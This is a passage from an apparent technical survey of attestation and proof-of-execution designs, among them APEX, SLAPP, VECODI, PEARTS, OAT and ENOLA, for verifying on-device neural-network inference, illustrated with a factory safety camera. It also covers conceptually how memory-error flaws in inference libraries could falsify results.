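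The definition limits the age of an answer but does not fix exactly when *F* runs. Malware could run *F* as soon as the request arrives, while the floor is empty, and delay the signed answer. The controller therefore needs a deadline, such as three seconds after the request, so that any answer it accepts describes the floor at some point within that time.

### APEX and the flag that software cannot set

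SMART, an attestation design from 2012, measured a program and then jumped to its first instruction. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that this shows only that the program started. Malware could interrupt it and never let it resume, the device could restart halfway through, or a DMA controller could overwrite the code or the result. With APEX, the device instead runs the program first, then attests the code and output together with a bit called EXEC that records whether anything interfered.

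The design targets chips such as the MSP430, which has a few kilobytes of memory and no TEE. An added circuit monitors the address of the current instruction, every write to memory, DMA activity and interrupts. It sets EXEC to 1 when the processor reaches the first instruction of *F*, and back to 0 as soon as any of the conditions below fails. Software can read the bit but not write it, and can return it to 1 only by restarting *F* from the beginning.

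| Condition for EXEC to stay at 1 | What malware could do without it |
|---|---|
| The processor enters *F* at its first instruction and leaves it at its last | Skip the model and jump to the code that reports a result |
| No interrupt, restart or DMA activity occurs while *F* runs | Change intermediate results, or resume *F* at the wrong instruction |
| The code of *F* stays the same until the attestation is complete | Run different code, then put the expected code back before the measurement |
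| Only *F* writes to the output area until the attestation is complete | Replace "person" with "no person" |
| The nonce and the recorded memory boundaries stay the same | Attach an old run to a new nonce, or run one piece of code and attest another |

Attestation code in read-only memory then computes a MAC over the function, its output, the nonce, the memory boundaries and EXEC. The verifier computes a MAC over the same items with EXEC set to 1, so the two MACs differ if the run broke any condition.

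The team wrote these conditions as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for describing how a system behaves over time. A program called a model checker confirmed that the circuit satisfies them in every state it can reach, and the team proved that together they imply the security definition. The proof assumes that the processor meets its specification, and it does not cover physical attacks.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019), reports that the circuit and the attestation hardware it builds on together added 44 registers to the processor's 691, and 302 look-up tables (the basic logic blocks of a reprogrammable chip) to its 1,904. Computing a proof over 8 KB of memory took about 900 milliseconds at 8 MHz. As a demonstration, the team adapted an existing fire sensor program to prove its temperature readings, which took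 about 30 additional lines of code.

This overhead is modest, but a manufacturer would have to build the circuit into the chip. The tests used a reprogrammable chip. A plant that buys ordinary microcontrollers needs a design that works with its existing hardware.

### Proofs on an existing chip

*Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) uses TrustZone-M instead of a new circuit. Its system, SLAPP, runs on the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, the same board used in the attestation and inference tests described earlier. The Secure World checks the request, disables interrupts, hashes the Normal World's program memory and calls *F* in the Normal World. When *F* returns, the Secure World signs the hash together with the output. Before deployment, the verifier must also check that *F* never re-enables interrupts.

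SLAPP adds protection for data that *F* keeps between runs. The plant's camera would need this if it had to classify three pictures in a row as "no person" before reporting that result, because it would have to store a count between pictures. Malware could set that count to two, and then a single misclassified picture would produce a false report. With SLAPP, *F* passes its stored data to the Secure World at the end of each run, and the Secure World keeps a hash. If the data do not match the hash at the start of the next run, the Secure World does not produce a proof. The verifier does not receive the data.

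For a simple sensor function, the whole process took 0.67 seconds with a shared key and about one second with an ordinary signature. With SPHINCS+, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, it took about 20 seconds, which is far too long for a camera that guards a moving machine. Hashing 256 KB of program memory took nearly all the time in the shared-key version. SLAPP must repeat this hashing for every proof because malware can change the program between runs.

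### Where to run the model

VECODI, the design by Kiri and colleagues, adds the goal of letting a provider put a model on a device without revealing it. A verifier should still be able to check each result, and the design should add little trusted code, memory use and delay. Kiri and colleagues examine the three usual places to run a model and find that none meets all of these goals.

If everything runs in the Normal World, the model can use most of the chip's memory and run at full speed. But malware can copy the model and, if the signing key is there too, sign any answer.

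If everything runs in the Secure World, malware cannot reach the model or the key, but the 76.375 KB test model exceeds the Secure World's 64 KB of working memory. The supplier also has to update the most trusted code on the chip for every new sensor or model. When Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes moved a small training program for predicting electricity use into the Secure World, the permanent storage needed there rose from 17.4 to 71.3 KB and the working memory from 4.7 to 32 KB.

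### Splitting a model between the two worlds

The third option is to divide the model. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on protecting models on devices, sorts systems that do this into those that shield whole layers and those that shield only parts of layers. At one extreme, MLCapsule puts every layer in the TEE. Other systems protect only the simple non-linear steps between layers, such as replacing negative sums with zero. They leave the large multiplications outside the TEE with disguised weights, so the calculation must cross the TEE boundary repeatedly.

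Kiri and colleagues follow an earlier system, SecureQNN, and treat the last three layers as private. In their test model, a small version of the image classifier ResNet, these layers take up 38.625 KB and the rest 37.75 KB. The private part would fit into the Secure World, but the code that runs it would have to be there too. *Amulet* points out that the exposed layers still contain some of what the model learned, so secrecy is only partial. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences for on-device AI, concludes that such schemes shift the overhead to secure memory and to coordination between the two worlds.

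Splitting the model alone does little for integrity. If the camera runs only the last three layers in the Secure World, malware in the Normal World could run the early layers on a picture of an empty floor, save the intermediate numbers and hand them to the Secure World whenever someone approaches the machine. The last three layers would then correctly compute "no person" from false data, and a signature from the Secure World would make the answer look genuine. A design can add checks against this. TSQP, one of the systems in the review, combines its split with an integrity monitor.

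### A third environment on the chip

VECODI runs the inference in what Kiri and colleagues call Shangri-La, an environment between the Normal World and the Secure World. Code there can use the Normal World's memory and peripherals but cannot access the Secure World. The Normal World cannot change this code or read the private weights. TrustZone-M has no such middle level, so the Secure World creates one by changing which parts of memory count as secure while the device is running.

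On the test board, Secure World code can define up to eight memory regions with their own security settings, and anything outside them counts as secure. At start-up, one region covers the Normal World's storage and another covers its working memory. The Secure World can lock the inference code and weights without moving anything in memory. It redraws the regions to leave gaps where the code and weights are stored, and closes the gaps to unlock them.

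Five operations control this process.

| Operation | Code and public weights | Private weights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Open to the Normal World | Present only in encrypted form | Done before deployment |
| Authorize | No change | No change | 457.03 ms |
| Create | Checked and locked | Decrypted into locked working memory | 76.57 ms |
| Execute | Open during the run, then locked again | Open during the run, then locked again | 1,161.76 ms |
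| Destroy | Open again | Decrypted copy erased | 2.64 ms |

**Provision** happens in the factory or through a verified update. It gives the Secure World a hash that identifies the code and weights, the address where *F* starts, the key for decrypting the private weights, the provider's public key, and a usage counter set to zero. The code and weights are stored in the Normal World, where malware can alter them, but the change will show up later.

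**Authorize** determines who may request inferences and how many. The provider signs this permission, and the Secure World checks the signature. The limit makes it harder to copy a model by querying it a huge number of times and training an imitation on the answers. A low limit on a safety camera could interrupt production, because the machine would have to stop once the camera reached it. The provider could set the limit high enough to last for the camera's lifetime.

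**Create** hashes the code and weights and compares the result with the stored value. If malware has altered them, the operation fails. Otherwise, the Secure World locks them, reserves working memory for the private weights and decrypts them there. The published pseudocode computes the hash before it locks the memory. Locking the memory first would be safer, because nothing could then change between the two steps.

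**Execute** checks that the request has an authorised signature, that its counter value is higher than the last one used and that the limit has not been reached. It then switches off interrupts, sets up a separate stack (working space for the function's temporary data), marks the code and weights as non-secure and calls *F*. While this memory is open, malware cannot run because the chip's only processor core is running *F*. When *F* finishes, the Secure World erases the stack, locks the memory again, updates the counter and signs the result if the request asked for a proof.

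The code has to be non-secure during the run because code in secure memory would have the Secure World's privileges. With Shangri-La, a flaw in the inference library could affect the inference and reveal the private weights, but it could not give access to the signing key.

**Destroy** erases the decrypted weights and returns the memory to the Normal World. If the camera loses power first, decrypted weights may remain in working memory after a restart. Kiri and colleagues propose that the Secure World erase the memory at startup.

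Because the memory stays locked between runs, VECODI, unlike SLAPP, does not have to hash the whole program memory for every answer. It can also run Create and Destroy only at the start and end of a working session.

### What the token contains

The signed token in VECODI is

*T* = Sign(*sk*, *F* ‖ *u* ‖ *D* ‖ *I* ‖ *O* ‖ *pk*).

Here *u* is the counter value from the request, which serves as the nonce. *D* identifies the weights, *I* contains public settings such as preprocessing parameters, *O* is the result and *pk* is the provider's public key. The controller already has all of these except *O*, which arrives with the token, so it can check the signature.

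The picture is not on the list. The proven code of *F* includes the steps that fetch the picture, so the controller would need it only to repeat the inference. Leaving it out protects the workers' privacy and avoids sending 9,216 bytes with every answer.

A drawback is that an inspector has no picture to examine after an accident. The camera's supplier could solve this by having the camera store the picture and having *F* include the picture's SHA-256 hash in its output, which would add 32 bytes. An inspector could then confirm that the stored picture was the one that produced a particular "no person" answer.

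### What the proof costs

Kiri and colleagues compare VECODI with a design that runs everything in the Secure World and needs 34,865 lines of trusted code, most of them from CMSIS-NN, Arm's library for neural networks on microcontrollers. VECODI needs 1,523 lines, or 4.36% as many: 264 for Authorize, 576 for Create, 451 for Execute and 232 for Destroy. This code stays the same when the supplier changes the model or sensor.

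The 1,523 lines cover only these four operations. They get their cryptography from Trusted Firmware-M, a standard software package for the Secure World, which also has to be correct. More importantly, whether *F* calculates the right answer still depends on the inference code, the other 33,000 or so lines. If the library contains an error, the camera may report "no person" with a valid token, because the 1,523 lines protect only the key and the claim that *F* ran.

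The timing test compared VECODI with an unprotected version in the Normal World, because the model does not fit in the Secure World. Averaged over 100 runs, an inference took 1,160.93 milliseconds without protection and 1,161.76 with VECODI, an increase of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%.

This overhead excludes the signature, which takes another 230.38 milliseconds, about 20% of the inference time. Kiri and colleagues leave it out because the design they compare with would also have to sign its results. This fairly measures what Shangri-La adds, but a plant that now uses cameras without signatures would have both the overhead and the signing time added. An inference with a signature takes about 1.39 seconds, or about 1.66 seconds when the picture arrives over the serial link, as in the camera demonstration.

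The total may be higher. Authorize, which mainly checks one signature, takes 457 milliseconds. Execute also checks a signature on every request, but Kiri and colleagues do not list that time separately. If the check takes as long as it does in Authorize and the 1,161.76 milliseconds do not include it, the controller would wait about 2.1 seconds for an answer.

A shared key would remove most of this delay. In SLAPP, the final step took about one millisecond with a shared-key MAC. But a controller that holds the key could forge the camera's answers, so the proof would not convince an insurer who suspects the plant's owner. Kiri and colleagues suggest that the provider could hold the key and check proofs for everyone else, which would require a connection to the provider.

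Memory may be a tighter constraint than time. VECODI keeps the decrypted private weights in working memory, so a board with 256 KB of working memory could not keep the benchmark's 325 KB person detector entirely secret. The detector could instead stay in permanent storage as public weights, which the lock also protects from changes. This would be enough for the plant, which needs a correct answer more than a secret model.

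### How well the attacks were tested

Kiri and colleagues tested each of five attacks once. Normal World code tried to read the private weights in one test and to overwrite the locked code in another, and both attempts triggered a hardware fault. The Secure World rejected the other three attacks, which were a replayed request, a request made after the limit had run out and a request with a false model identifier. The camera demonstration consisted of ten inferences in a row.

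The five successful tests show that the basic checks work, but they are few for a security claim. None attacked the device while *F* was running, when its memory is accessible. The most obvious way to do so is through DMA. APEX treats any DMA activity during a run as a violation, whereas the published steps of Execute switch off interrupts but do not mention DMA transfers that malware started just before the call. Such a transfer could overwrite a weight or the result, or copy the private weights, without using the processor. Kiri and colleagues assume that the chip can restrict DMA access to each memory region, and the test board has a controller for this. An implementation would have to keep that restriction in place during the run, and a test should confirm that it does.

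The evidence for VECODI's security is therefore mainly the written argument that accompanies the design. APEX has stronger support because its circuit was examined with a model checker. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes helped design APEX, SLAPP and VECODI, so the three systems do not independently confirm one another. VECODI's code is public, so others can examine it.

### Four forgeries the controller can reject

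Suppose the controller sends a signed request with counter value 5,001 and malware controls the camera's ordinary software.

The malware cannot forge the answer "no person", because it would need a signature over "no person" and 5,001. It does not have the key, and the Secure World signs only what *F* has produced. Changing a genuine "person" to "no person" fails for the same reason. The malware also cannot repeat the inference until the answer is "no person", because the Secure World accepts 5,001 only once.

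A compromised camera at a machine may forward the controller's request to another camera of the same type, which is looking at an empty storeroom. The second camera signs the answer with its own key, so the signature fails when the controller checks it with the public key of the camera at the machine. This check works only if every camera has a different key and the installer has entered the right one in the controller.

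If the attacker replaces the model with one that fails to detect people, its hash will be wrong and Create will not prepare the model. If the attacker uses an older model that the provider once approved, Create may accept it, but the token will contain that model's identifier. The controller therefore needs a record of the current identifier and must reject all others.

Finally, the malware may try to stop the inference halfway, or call only the last part of *F*, which writes the result. Execute always starts *F* at the beginning and signs only after *F* has returned, so the camera produces no token if it restarts during the run. Calling part of *F* directly produces no token either, because the Secure World is not involved.

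### What a valid proof leaves open

A token shows that *F* ran, but *F* may contain bugs. An attacker who controls the data on the camera's serial link could send more bytes than the driver expects and overwrite memory that determines what the processor does next. *F* would then run from start to finish and return an answer the attacker chose, with a valid token. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) confirms that APEX, too, does not protect against such attacks by default.

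De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that the verifier should look for bugs before deployment, since it has more computing power than the device. Another option is control-flow attestation, in which the device also reports the path the processor took through the program. *Tiny-CFA* builds a version of this on top of proofs of execution. According to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, even the smallest of three designs that do it entirely in hardware would roughly double the logic of an MSP430, a small microcontroller, and quadruple its registers.

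VECODI's threat model also excludes physical attacks. An attacker who copied the signing key with the glitching attack described earlier could produce valid tokens without running an inference.

Bit flips are a related problem because Execute does not hash the weights again. The token identifies them by a value that the Secure World has stored, so if radiation changes a weight after Create, the camera will use the altered weight and still produce valid tokens. Running Destroy and Create again would check the public weights and restore the private ones from their encrypted copy. This takes about 79 milliseconds for the test model, so doing it once a minute would use about 0.13% of the processor's time.

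The protection also does not cover denial of service. Malware can skip the call to Execute or discard the answer. It could even forward every "no person" result and block every "person" result. This is another reason for the controller to treat a missing answer as "person" instead of sending another request while the machine keeps running.

VECODI's remaining limitation is that, to protect the run, it blocks interrupts on the camera for more than a second per inference, or about 1.4 seconds when the camera has to receive a picture first. During that time the camera cannot handle an incoming message or run any other task on schedule. Joia Neto and colleagues developed a form of proof that permits interruptions, and Kiri and colleagues suggest a similar extension based on *ASAP* (2022).

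Stopping all other software also keeps the protection's overhead low. On a server, other programs have to keep running, so the system described in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) checks nearly every memory write and indirect function call while the model runs. These checks multiplied the time per request by an average of 1.07 for one simple type of classifier and 2.13 for another.

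## Interrupts and memory errors during inference

A device that blocks interrupts for more than a second per inference will miss deadlines. An interrupt makes the processor pause its current program and run a handler, a short routine that deals with an event such as an expired timer or an incoming byte. If the camera's operating system keeps time with one interrupt per millisecond, it will miss more than a thousand during one inference. If the camera also had to send the controller a message every 200 milliseconds to show that it was working, the controller would treat the missing messages as a fault and stop the machine each time the camera processed a picture.

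*ASAP* illustrates the conflict with a syringe pump that starts an injection, sets a timer, sleeps, and stops the injection when the timer expires. APEX voids the proof if any interrupt occurs, so the pump's processor would have to stay awake and count down the time. This would drain the battery, and the pump would not respond if the patient pressed the cancel button. But if the pump allowed all interrupts, malware could trigger one during the injection and extend the timer.

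### Trusted interrupt handlers

ASAP was an early step towards a solution. The developer places the trusted handlers in the same memory region as the proven function *F*. The run remains valid if an interrupt leads to a handler in this region, but if it leads anywhere else, the hardware sets the EXEC flag to 0 and the proof fails. The hardware does the same if anything changes the vector table, the list of the handlers' start addresses. Otherwise, malware could change an entry to make an interrupt jump into the middle of *F*.

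This needs slightly less added hardware than APEX and adds no running time. It would let the pump respond to its timer and cancel button. But it still requires a modified chip, and the operating system's own timer would void every proof unless the operating system became part of *F*, in which case the verifier would have to trust all of the operating system's code.

### PEARTS: a proof that can pause

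PEARTS, a system by Joia Neto and colleagues, lets an unmodified operating system interrupt the proven function. It uses TrustZone-M on the same NUCLEO board as VECODI and runs alongside FreeRTOS. PEARTS treats FreeRTOS as untrusted because FreeRTOS usually runs with the same privileges as its tasks, so a flaw in one task can expose everything in the Normal World.

The non-interference condition introduced earlier for sensor settings forbids untrusted code from modifying any address that *F* uses. With interrupts, the condition must also hold while *F* is paused. This is still not enough, because malware could resume *F* at the wrong instruction, or much too late, without touching *F*'s memory. Joia Neto and colleagues therefore require five properties.

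| Property | What could go wrong on the camera | How PEARTS responds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code | Malware replaces part of the inference code during a pause | Hashes the code at the start and detects access during pauses |
| Execution flow | *F* resumes after the model, at the instruction that reports a result | Keeps the correct return address in the Secure World |
| Context | Malware overwrites intermediate results or changes the exposure | Detects access to the data and peripherals that *F* uses |
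| Timing | Malware delays *F* until the picture is out of date | Logs every pause, using a timer that only the Secure World controls |
| Availability of the operating system | Another task misses its deadline because *F* keeps the processor | Lets interrupts through and does not block other tasks |

The code and data of *F* are in an elastic secure region, a part of memory that the Secure World can switch between secure and non-secure. The region is non-secure while *F* runs and secure while *F* is paused, so any access by other software during a pause causes a hardware fault.

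FreeRTOS cannot manage a task whose memory it cannot access, so PEARTS gives it a shadow task, an ordinary task that stands in for *F*. When FreeRTOS runs it, the shadow task sends the Secure World a request to start or resume *F*. The shadow task also passes requests from *F*, such as a request to sleep for ten seconds, to FreeRTOS. *F* may not request data from FreeRTOS, which could supply false data if compromised, so *F* has to read the sensor itself.

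### One interrupt during an inference

Suppose the camera is halfway through a layer of the model when the operating system's timer expires. The interrupt first leads to a dispatcher in the Secure World. The dispatcher saves the processor's registers, including the address where *F* has to resume, and makes the elastic region secure. It does the same with the peripherals that *F* uses and opens the others to the Normal World. Then it adds an entry to the timing log,

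*e* = [*Op*, *Src*, *Dst*, *Args*, *t*],

where *Op* is the type of interrupt or system call, *Src* and *Dst* are the addresses before and after the switch, *Args* contains any arguments and *t* is the time. Only now does the operating system's own handler run.

Usually, this handler only counts the tick. The Secure World then reopens the region, restores the registers, logs the time and resumes *F* where it stopped. If another task is due, the Secure World instead hands control to the shadow task, which FreeRTOS pauses like any other task. *F* resumes when FreeRTOS next runs the shadow task.

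Malware might use the pause to overwrite an intermediate result. The attempt causes a fault, which the Secure World records in an interference log. The Secure World then opens the region and allows the access, because the software responsible might have an urgent job. *F* may therefore continue with corrupted data, but the verifier will learn of the interference.

When *F* finishes, the Secure World computes

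σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*F*) ‖ *N* ‖ *E* ‖ *T* ‖ *O*),

where H(*F*) is the hash taken at the start, *N* the nonce, *E* the interference log, *T* the timing log and *O* the output. The controller should accept "no person" only if the signature, hash and nonce are correct, *E* is empty and the pauses in *T* are short enough. Malware can still spoil every proof by touching the region once per inference, so the controller has to treat a rejected report like a missing one.

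PEARTS also covers DMA, which VECODI's tests did not address. It checks at the start whether any DMA channel is set to write to the region. During the run, Normal World software can configure DMA transfers only through the Secure World.

### What the interruptions cost

Joia Neto and colleagues measured each operation on the NUCLEO board's 110 MHz processor. The times below are the longest they observed.

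| Operation | Processor cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from *F* to another program's interrupt handler | 119 | 1.1 µs |
| Returning to *F* | 85 | 0.8 µs |
| Passing on a system call from *F* | 77 | 0.7 µs |
| Recording an interference | 92 | 0.8 µs |
| Starting a proof | 8,512 | 77 µs |
| Finishing a proof | 14,332 | 130 µs |

PEARTS was tested on eight small programs, including sensor applications and a checksum calculation, with a timer interrupt every millisecond. It increased the running time by 10.6% to 19.8% when *F* was the only task, and by up to 26.8% with eight other tasks. Raising the interrupt rate to 8,000 a second added less than one percentage point to the overhead.

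Interrupts explain little of the overhead. At 1,000 interrupts a second, they take 204 of every 110,000 cycles, or about 0.2%. Most of the rest probably comes from starting and finishing the proof, which takes at least 0.1 milliseconds, since each program seems to have run for only about a millisecond, judging by the small logs. This fixed time would be a much smaller share of an inference that takes more than a second.

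However, PEARTS hashes *F* at the start of each proof, which would take the camera about 0.3 seconds for the 325 KB model at the speed measured for SMARM. If the operating system could not interrupt the hashing, the camera could miss deadlines before the inference began. Proofs would also take longer with a signature than with the shared key that the prototype uses.

The timing log would also grow too large. In the tests, reports ranged from 84 to 244 bytes in steps of 20, which suggests that each interrupt adds about 20 bytes. An inference of 1,162 milliseconds with a tick every millisecond would then need about 23 KB, but PEARTS reserves only 2.4 KB. Joia Neto and colleagues suggest sending the log in parts, or letting the verifier set acceptable pause times in advance so that the device can report a simple yes or no. The second option suits the camera better, because the controller needs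 a quick decision and doesn't need the individual timestamps.

PEARTS does not force a compromised operating system to schedule tasks correctly. It also does not keep the model secret or protect *F* from its own bugs.

### A valid proof from a hijacked program

The attack mentioned earlier, in which a sensor sends more data than the driver expects, can falsify the model's answer in two ways. Suppose the driver reserves 9,216 bytes for each picture but copies as many bytes as the sensor reports. If a counterfeit sensor reports and sends 9,300 bytes, the driver writes the last 84 over whatever comes next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, one of the most common memory errors.

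The overwritten memory may contain the driver's return address, which is the address where the processor continues when the driver finishes. The attacker can replace it with the address of the code that reports "no person". This control-flow hijack makes the processor skip the model. Alternatively, the overflow might raise the threshold for "person" from 0.5 to 0.999. In this kind of attack, called a data-only attack, the processor executes every step in the right order but reaches the wrong answer.

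In both attacks, the Secure World signs the false answer because the code and its hash are intact and *F* itself made the harmful write, which does not violate the non-interference condition.

Inference libraries can make the effect of an overflow predictable. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) describes how TensorFlow Lite Micro avoids dynamic memory allocation and packs temporary buffers closely together to reuse the space. An overflow from one buffer may therefore overwrite another layer's results. Cameras with the same firmware and model would normally have the same memory layout, so an attacker could work out which bytes to write on one camera and use them on all the others.

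### Published flaws in inference libraries

Vulnerability databases list several types of memory error in the libraries that load and run models. Many arise when a library calculates how much memory it needs. A library may multiply an array's dimensions using 32-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2³². It would then count only 65,536 values in an array of 65,536 × 65,537. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42627* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a mistake in Arm NN, an inference library for Arm processors. A crafted model could get past the size check and make the library read beyond its buffer.

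ExecuTorch, the PyTorch project's library for running models on phones and embedded devices, had three flaws of this kind. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30404* (2025) describes one that made memory allocations overlap, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30405* (2025) one that placed objects outside their allocated memory, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54952* (2025) one that made memory regions too small. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) covers a group of buffer overflows. All four entries concern flaws in model loading that might let an attacker run code, and each has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

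In other cases, the library reserves enough memory but writes to the wrong place. *CVE-2022-23561* (2022), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes how a crafted model could make TensorFlow Lite overwrite the list that its memory allocator uses, which under certain conditions would let the attacker write anywhere in memory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-936* describes a three-dimensional layer that moved forward by the wrong number of values after adding each bias. By choosing the model's biases, an attacker could control the values written past the buffer. The attack worked only with the library's reference code for the layer.

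Of these libraries, the plant's camera would probably use TensorFlow Lite Micro. OSV's *CVE-2022-35938* (2022) describes a flaw in its GatherNd operation, which picks selected values out of an array. Certain inputs could make the operation crash or read outside the array. This is less dangerous than a flaw that lets an attacker write to memory.

The software of chips that speed up inference can also have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0150* (2026) reports a possible out-of-bounds write in the firmware of the Edge TPU, Google's inference chip. An attacker must already have the highest privileges on the device to exploit it.

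Most of these attacks need a crafted model. A camera that accepts only signed models would stop an outsider from supplying one, but not a malicious supplier whose signature the camera trusts. Ordinary input can be dangerous too. *IvySyn* (2022), a tool that searches machine-learning frameworks for bugs, found an operation in the full version of TensorFlow that calculated a write position from its input values. The operation checked whether the position was too high, but not whether it was negative. An attacker could use a negative position to take over the program's control flow or data.

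Memory errors were the second most common cause of the vulnerabilities examined in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022). Valgrind, a tool that watches a program's memory use during tests, could detect about half of the vulnerabilities caused by these errors. Developers should run such a tool before release, but they cannot rely on it to find everything. They should test the camera's driver just as carefully, because it handles data from outside and far fewer people are likely to have examined it than a public machine-learning library.

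### Reporting the path through the program

Control-flow attestation can expose a hijack inside *F* if the verifier can compare the reported path with the paths the program permits. The compiler can generate a graph of all permitted moves between the program's basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions with no branches inside them. If the driver returned to the reporting code instead of its caller, the reported path would contain a move that is not in the graph.

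A complete list of moves quickly becomes too long for a small device. C-FLAT, a system from 2016, sends hashes of the path instead. But a verifier cannot recover a path from its hash, so it needs the hash of every acceptable path. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion paths.

OAT, a system from 2020, combines a list with a hash. For each conditional branch, it records one bit to show whether the program took the branch. For a jump to an address that the program calculates, it records the address. Function returns are frequent, so OAT combines them in a single running hash:

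*H* ← Hash(*H* ‖ return address).

The verifier follows the recorded branches through the graph and keeps its own list of where each function should return. At the end, it compares its own hash with the device's. In the camera example, the verifier would use the correct return address and the device would use the attacker's, so the hashes would differ.

OAT also protects critical data. Its goal, operation execution integrity, requires that an operation follows a permitted path and that each critical variable *v* satisfies

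*V*_before(*v*, *u*) = *V*_after(*v*, *d*).

Here *u* is an instruction that reads *v*, and *d* is the last instruction that was supposed to change it. Whenever the program changes *v* properly, the Secure World stores a copy, which it compares with *v* before each use. If an overflow changes the threshold to 0.999, the copy still contains 0.5, and the check fails. OAT's compiler automatically protects variables that control branches. Programmers can mark others for protection, and the compiler also protects everything those depend on.

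### OAT's experiments

The OAT evaluation covered five programs: a syringe pump, a house alarm that takes a picture, a remote movement controller, a rover and a light controller. The protected operations took 2.7% longer on average. Overhead was highest for the rover, whose operation went from 2.55 to 2.66 seconds. Programs grew by 13%, and the evidence for one operation averaged about a quarter of a kilobyte. The evaluation also included three attacks that exploited flaws added to the programs. The attacks overwrote a function pointer, corrupted a critical variable and triggered an unintended operation, and OAT's evidence exposed all three.

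These tests used a board with a Cortex-A53 processor, which is much more powerful than a microcontroller. The programs also produced only thousands of recorded events during operations that lasted seconds. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) reports that OAT's overhead is 546% for full programs, and attributes the 2.7% figure to tests on partial code without loops or function calls. Inference code consists largely of loops, so the higher figure is more relevant to the camera.

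Checking OAT's evidence took 1.89 seconds on average. If the plant's controller waited for this check before each decision, a person could reach the machine in the meantime. An inspector could still use the evidence afterwards to find out whether an attacker had hijacked the camera.

### Neural networks take nearly the same path every time

Neural networks have unusually regular control flow. The model fixes the order of the layers, and the size of each layer determines how often its loops run. In *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, David, Duke and colleagues (2020) stress the flexibility of the library's interpreter, but once the supplier has chosen a model, the layers run in the same order for every picture.

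*BliMe Linter* (2024) reports a test that marked the input image of a TensorFlow Lite classifier as sensitive and looked for operations that depended on its contents. The test found only 27 violations involving branches and one involving a memory address. Seventeen of the branch violations came from functions that select the larger or smaller of two values, which many processors can do without a branch.

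If a developer removed the remaining branches that depend on the picture, every correct inference would follow the same path. The verifier would need only one reference hash per model, which would solve the main problem with C-FLAT and make verification very fast. The camera would still have to record the path, which includes loops that repeat the same few instructions an enormous number of times.

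### ENOLA: small reports, slow loops

ENOLA, the system by Armanuzzaman and colleagues, shortens the evidence by counting how often each basic block runs. It also computes two chains of authentication codes, one for branches and calls and one for returns:

*M*ᵢ = H(*K*, *M*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *d*ᵢ),

where *K* is a secret key and *d*ᵢ is the address of the next destination. The counts tell the verifier which blocks ran, and the chains let it check their order. The Cortex-M85, a recent Arm processor for microcontrollers, has an instruction that computes these codes in hardware. ENOLA keeps the results in two processor registers that other code does not use, so a buffer overflow cannot reach them.

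The report's size depends on how many different blocks run, not on how often they run. One test program had about four million control-flow events but produced a 592-byte report. Across Embench, a standard set of embedded programs, reports averaged 397 bytes, compared with 21,009 for Blast, an earlier system. This design would suit neural networks, which repeat a small number of blocks.

ENOLA slowed a syringe pump's main operation by 1.3%, but the Embench programs took 279% to 432% longer on average, depending on the compiler settings. With the same overhead as the Embench programs, the 1.16-second inference on the NUCLEO board would take 4.4 to 6.2 seconds, which is too long for deciding whether a moving machine should stop.

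If the camera recorded only the start and end of each layer, a model with a few dozen layers would produce perhaps a hundred events per inference, so the overhead should be small. These records would expose an attack that skipped the model but could miss one that altered the control flow within a layer. Armanuzzaman and colleagues also suggest recording whole functions to reduce the overhead, though they did not test this.

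ENOLA needs a processor with the new instruction, which the Cortex-M33 on the NUCLEO board lacks. ENOLA can handle interrupts, and doing so increased the running time of a simple test program by about 12%. It does not yet support nested interrupts or several tasks under a real-time operating system. PEARTS supports such tasks but does not check the path inside *F*. Joia Neto and colleagues propose combining PEARTS with control-flow attestation but do not measure the combination.

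### Corrupted data on the correct path

Control-flow attestation is limited in what it can detect because a neural network takes almost the same path through its code whether it finds a person or an empty floor. If an overflow replaces the picture, an intermediate result or the final label, the path may not change at all. ENOLA explicitly excludes data-only attacks.

Some corrupted data does affect the execution path. In ENOLA's syringe pump, the dose determines how many times a loop runs, such as 68 times for one setting and 75 for a slightly higher one. A verifier that has the requested dose can therefore detect a change. In a neural network, the loop counts depend on the size of the image, not its contents.

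OAT's checks on critical variables can detect data-only attacks, but they would be slow for a whole network. The label depends on the scores, which depend on the picture, the weights and every layer's results, so OAT's compiler would add all of these to the protected data. On the Cortex-A53 board, checking one read took about two microseconds and recording one write about eleven. A million checked reads would take about two seconds, and longer on a microcontroller. Protecting only the final scores, the threshold and the label would be faster, but an attacker could still change the picture or the results of an earlier layer.

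Simpler measures can prevent some of these attacks. The developer can store the threshold in flash, where an overflow in working memory cannot reach it and the hash of the code covers it. If DMA fetches the picture, the driver can set the transfer to stop after exactly 9,216 bytes, whatever length the sensor reports. The chip's memory protection unit, which controls access to regions of memory, can block writes to a small area just after the picture buffer. An overflow into this area then causes a fault before it reaches anything important, and the camera can respond to the fault by outputting "person".

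## Inference on accelerators and other machines

VECODI and PEARTS prove properties of code running on the microcontroller's own processor. Many devices offload most of a model's arithmetic to a neural accelerator on the same chip, a nearby gateway or an idle computer in the same home. The processor's proof then shows that the device requested an inference and received an answer, but not how the answer was computed.

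### Where the processor's guarantee ends

A neural accelerator is a circuit that performs many multiplications at once. If the plant's camera had one, the proven function *F* would write the addresses of the picture and the weights into the accelerator's registers, start it, wait, and read the scores. The accelerator fetches and writes data on its own, much as a DMA controller does. A proof that *F* ran covers the instructions that started the accelerator, but it does not show that the accelerator used the right weights, that its firmware was intact, or that an earlier job started by malware was no longer writing to the same memory.

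Servers have the same gap. Chantasantitam and colleagues state that their monitor cannot detect memory writes by a graphics processor (GPU), because the monitor covers only code running on the main processor.

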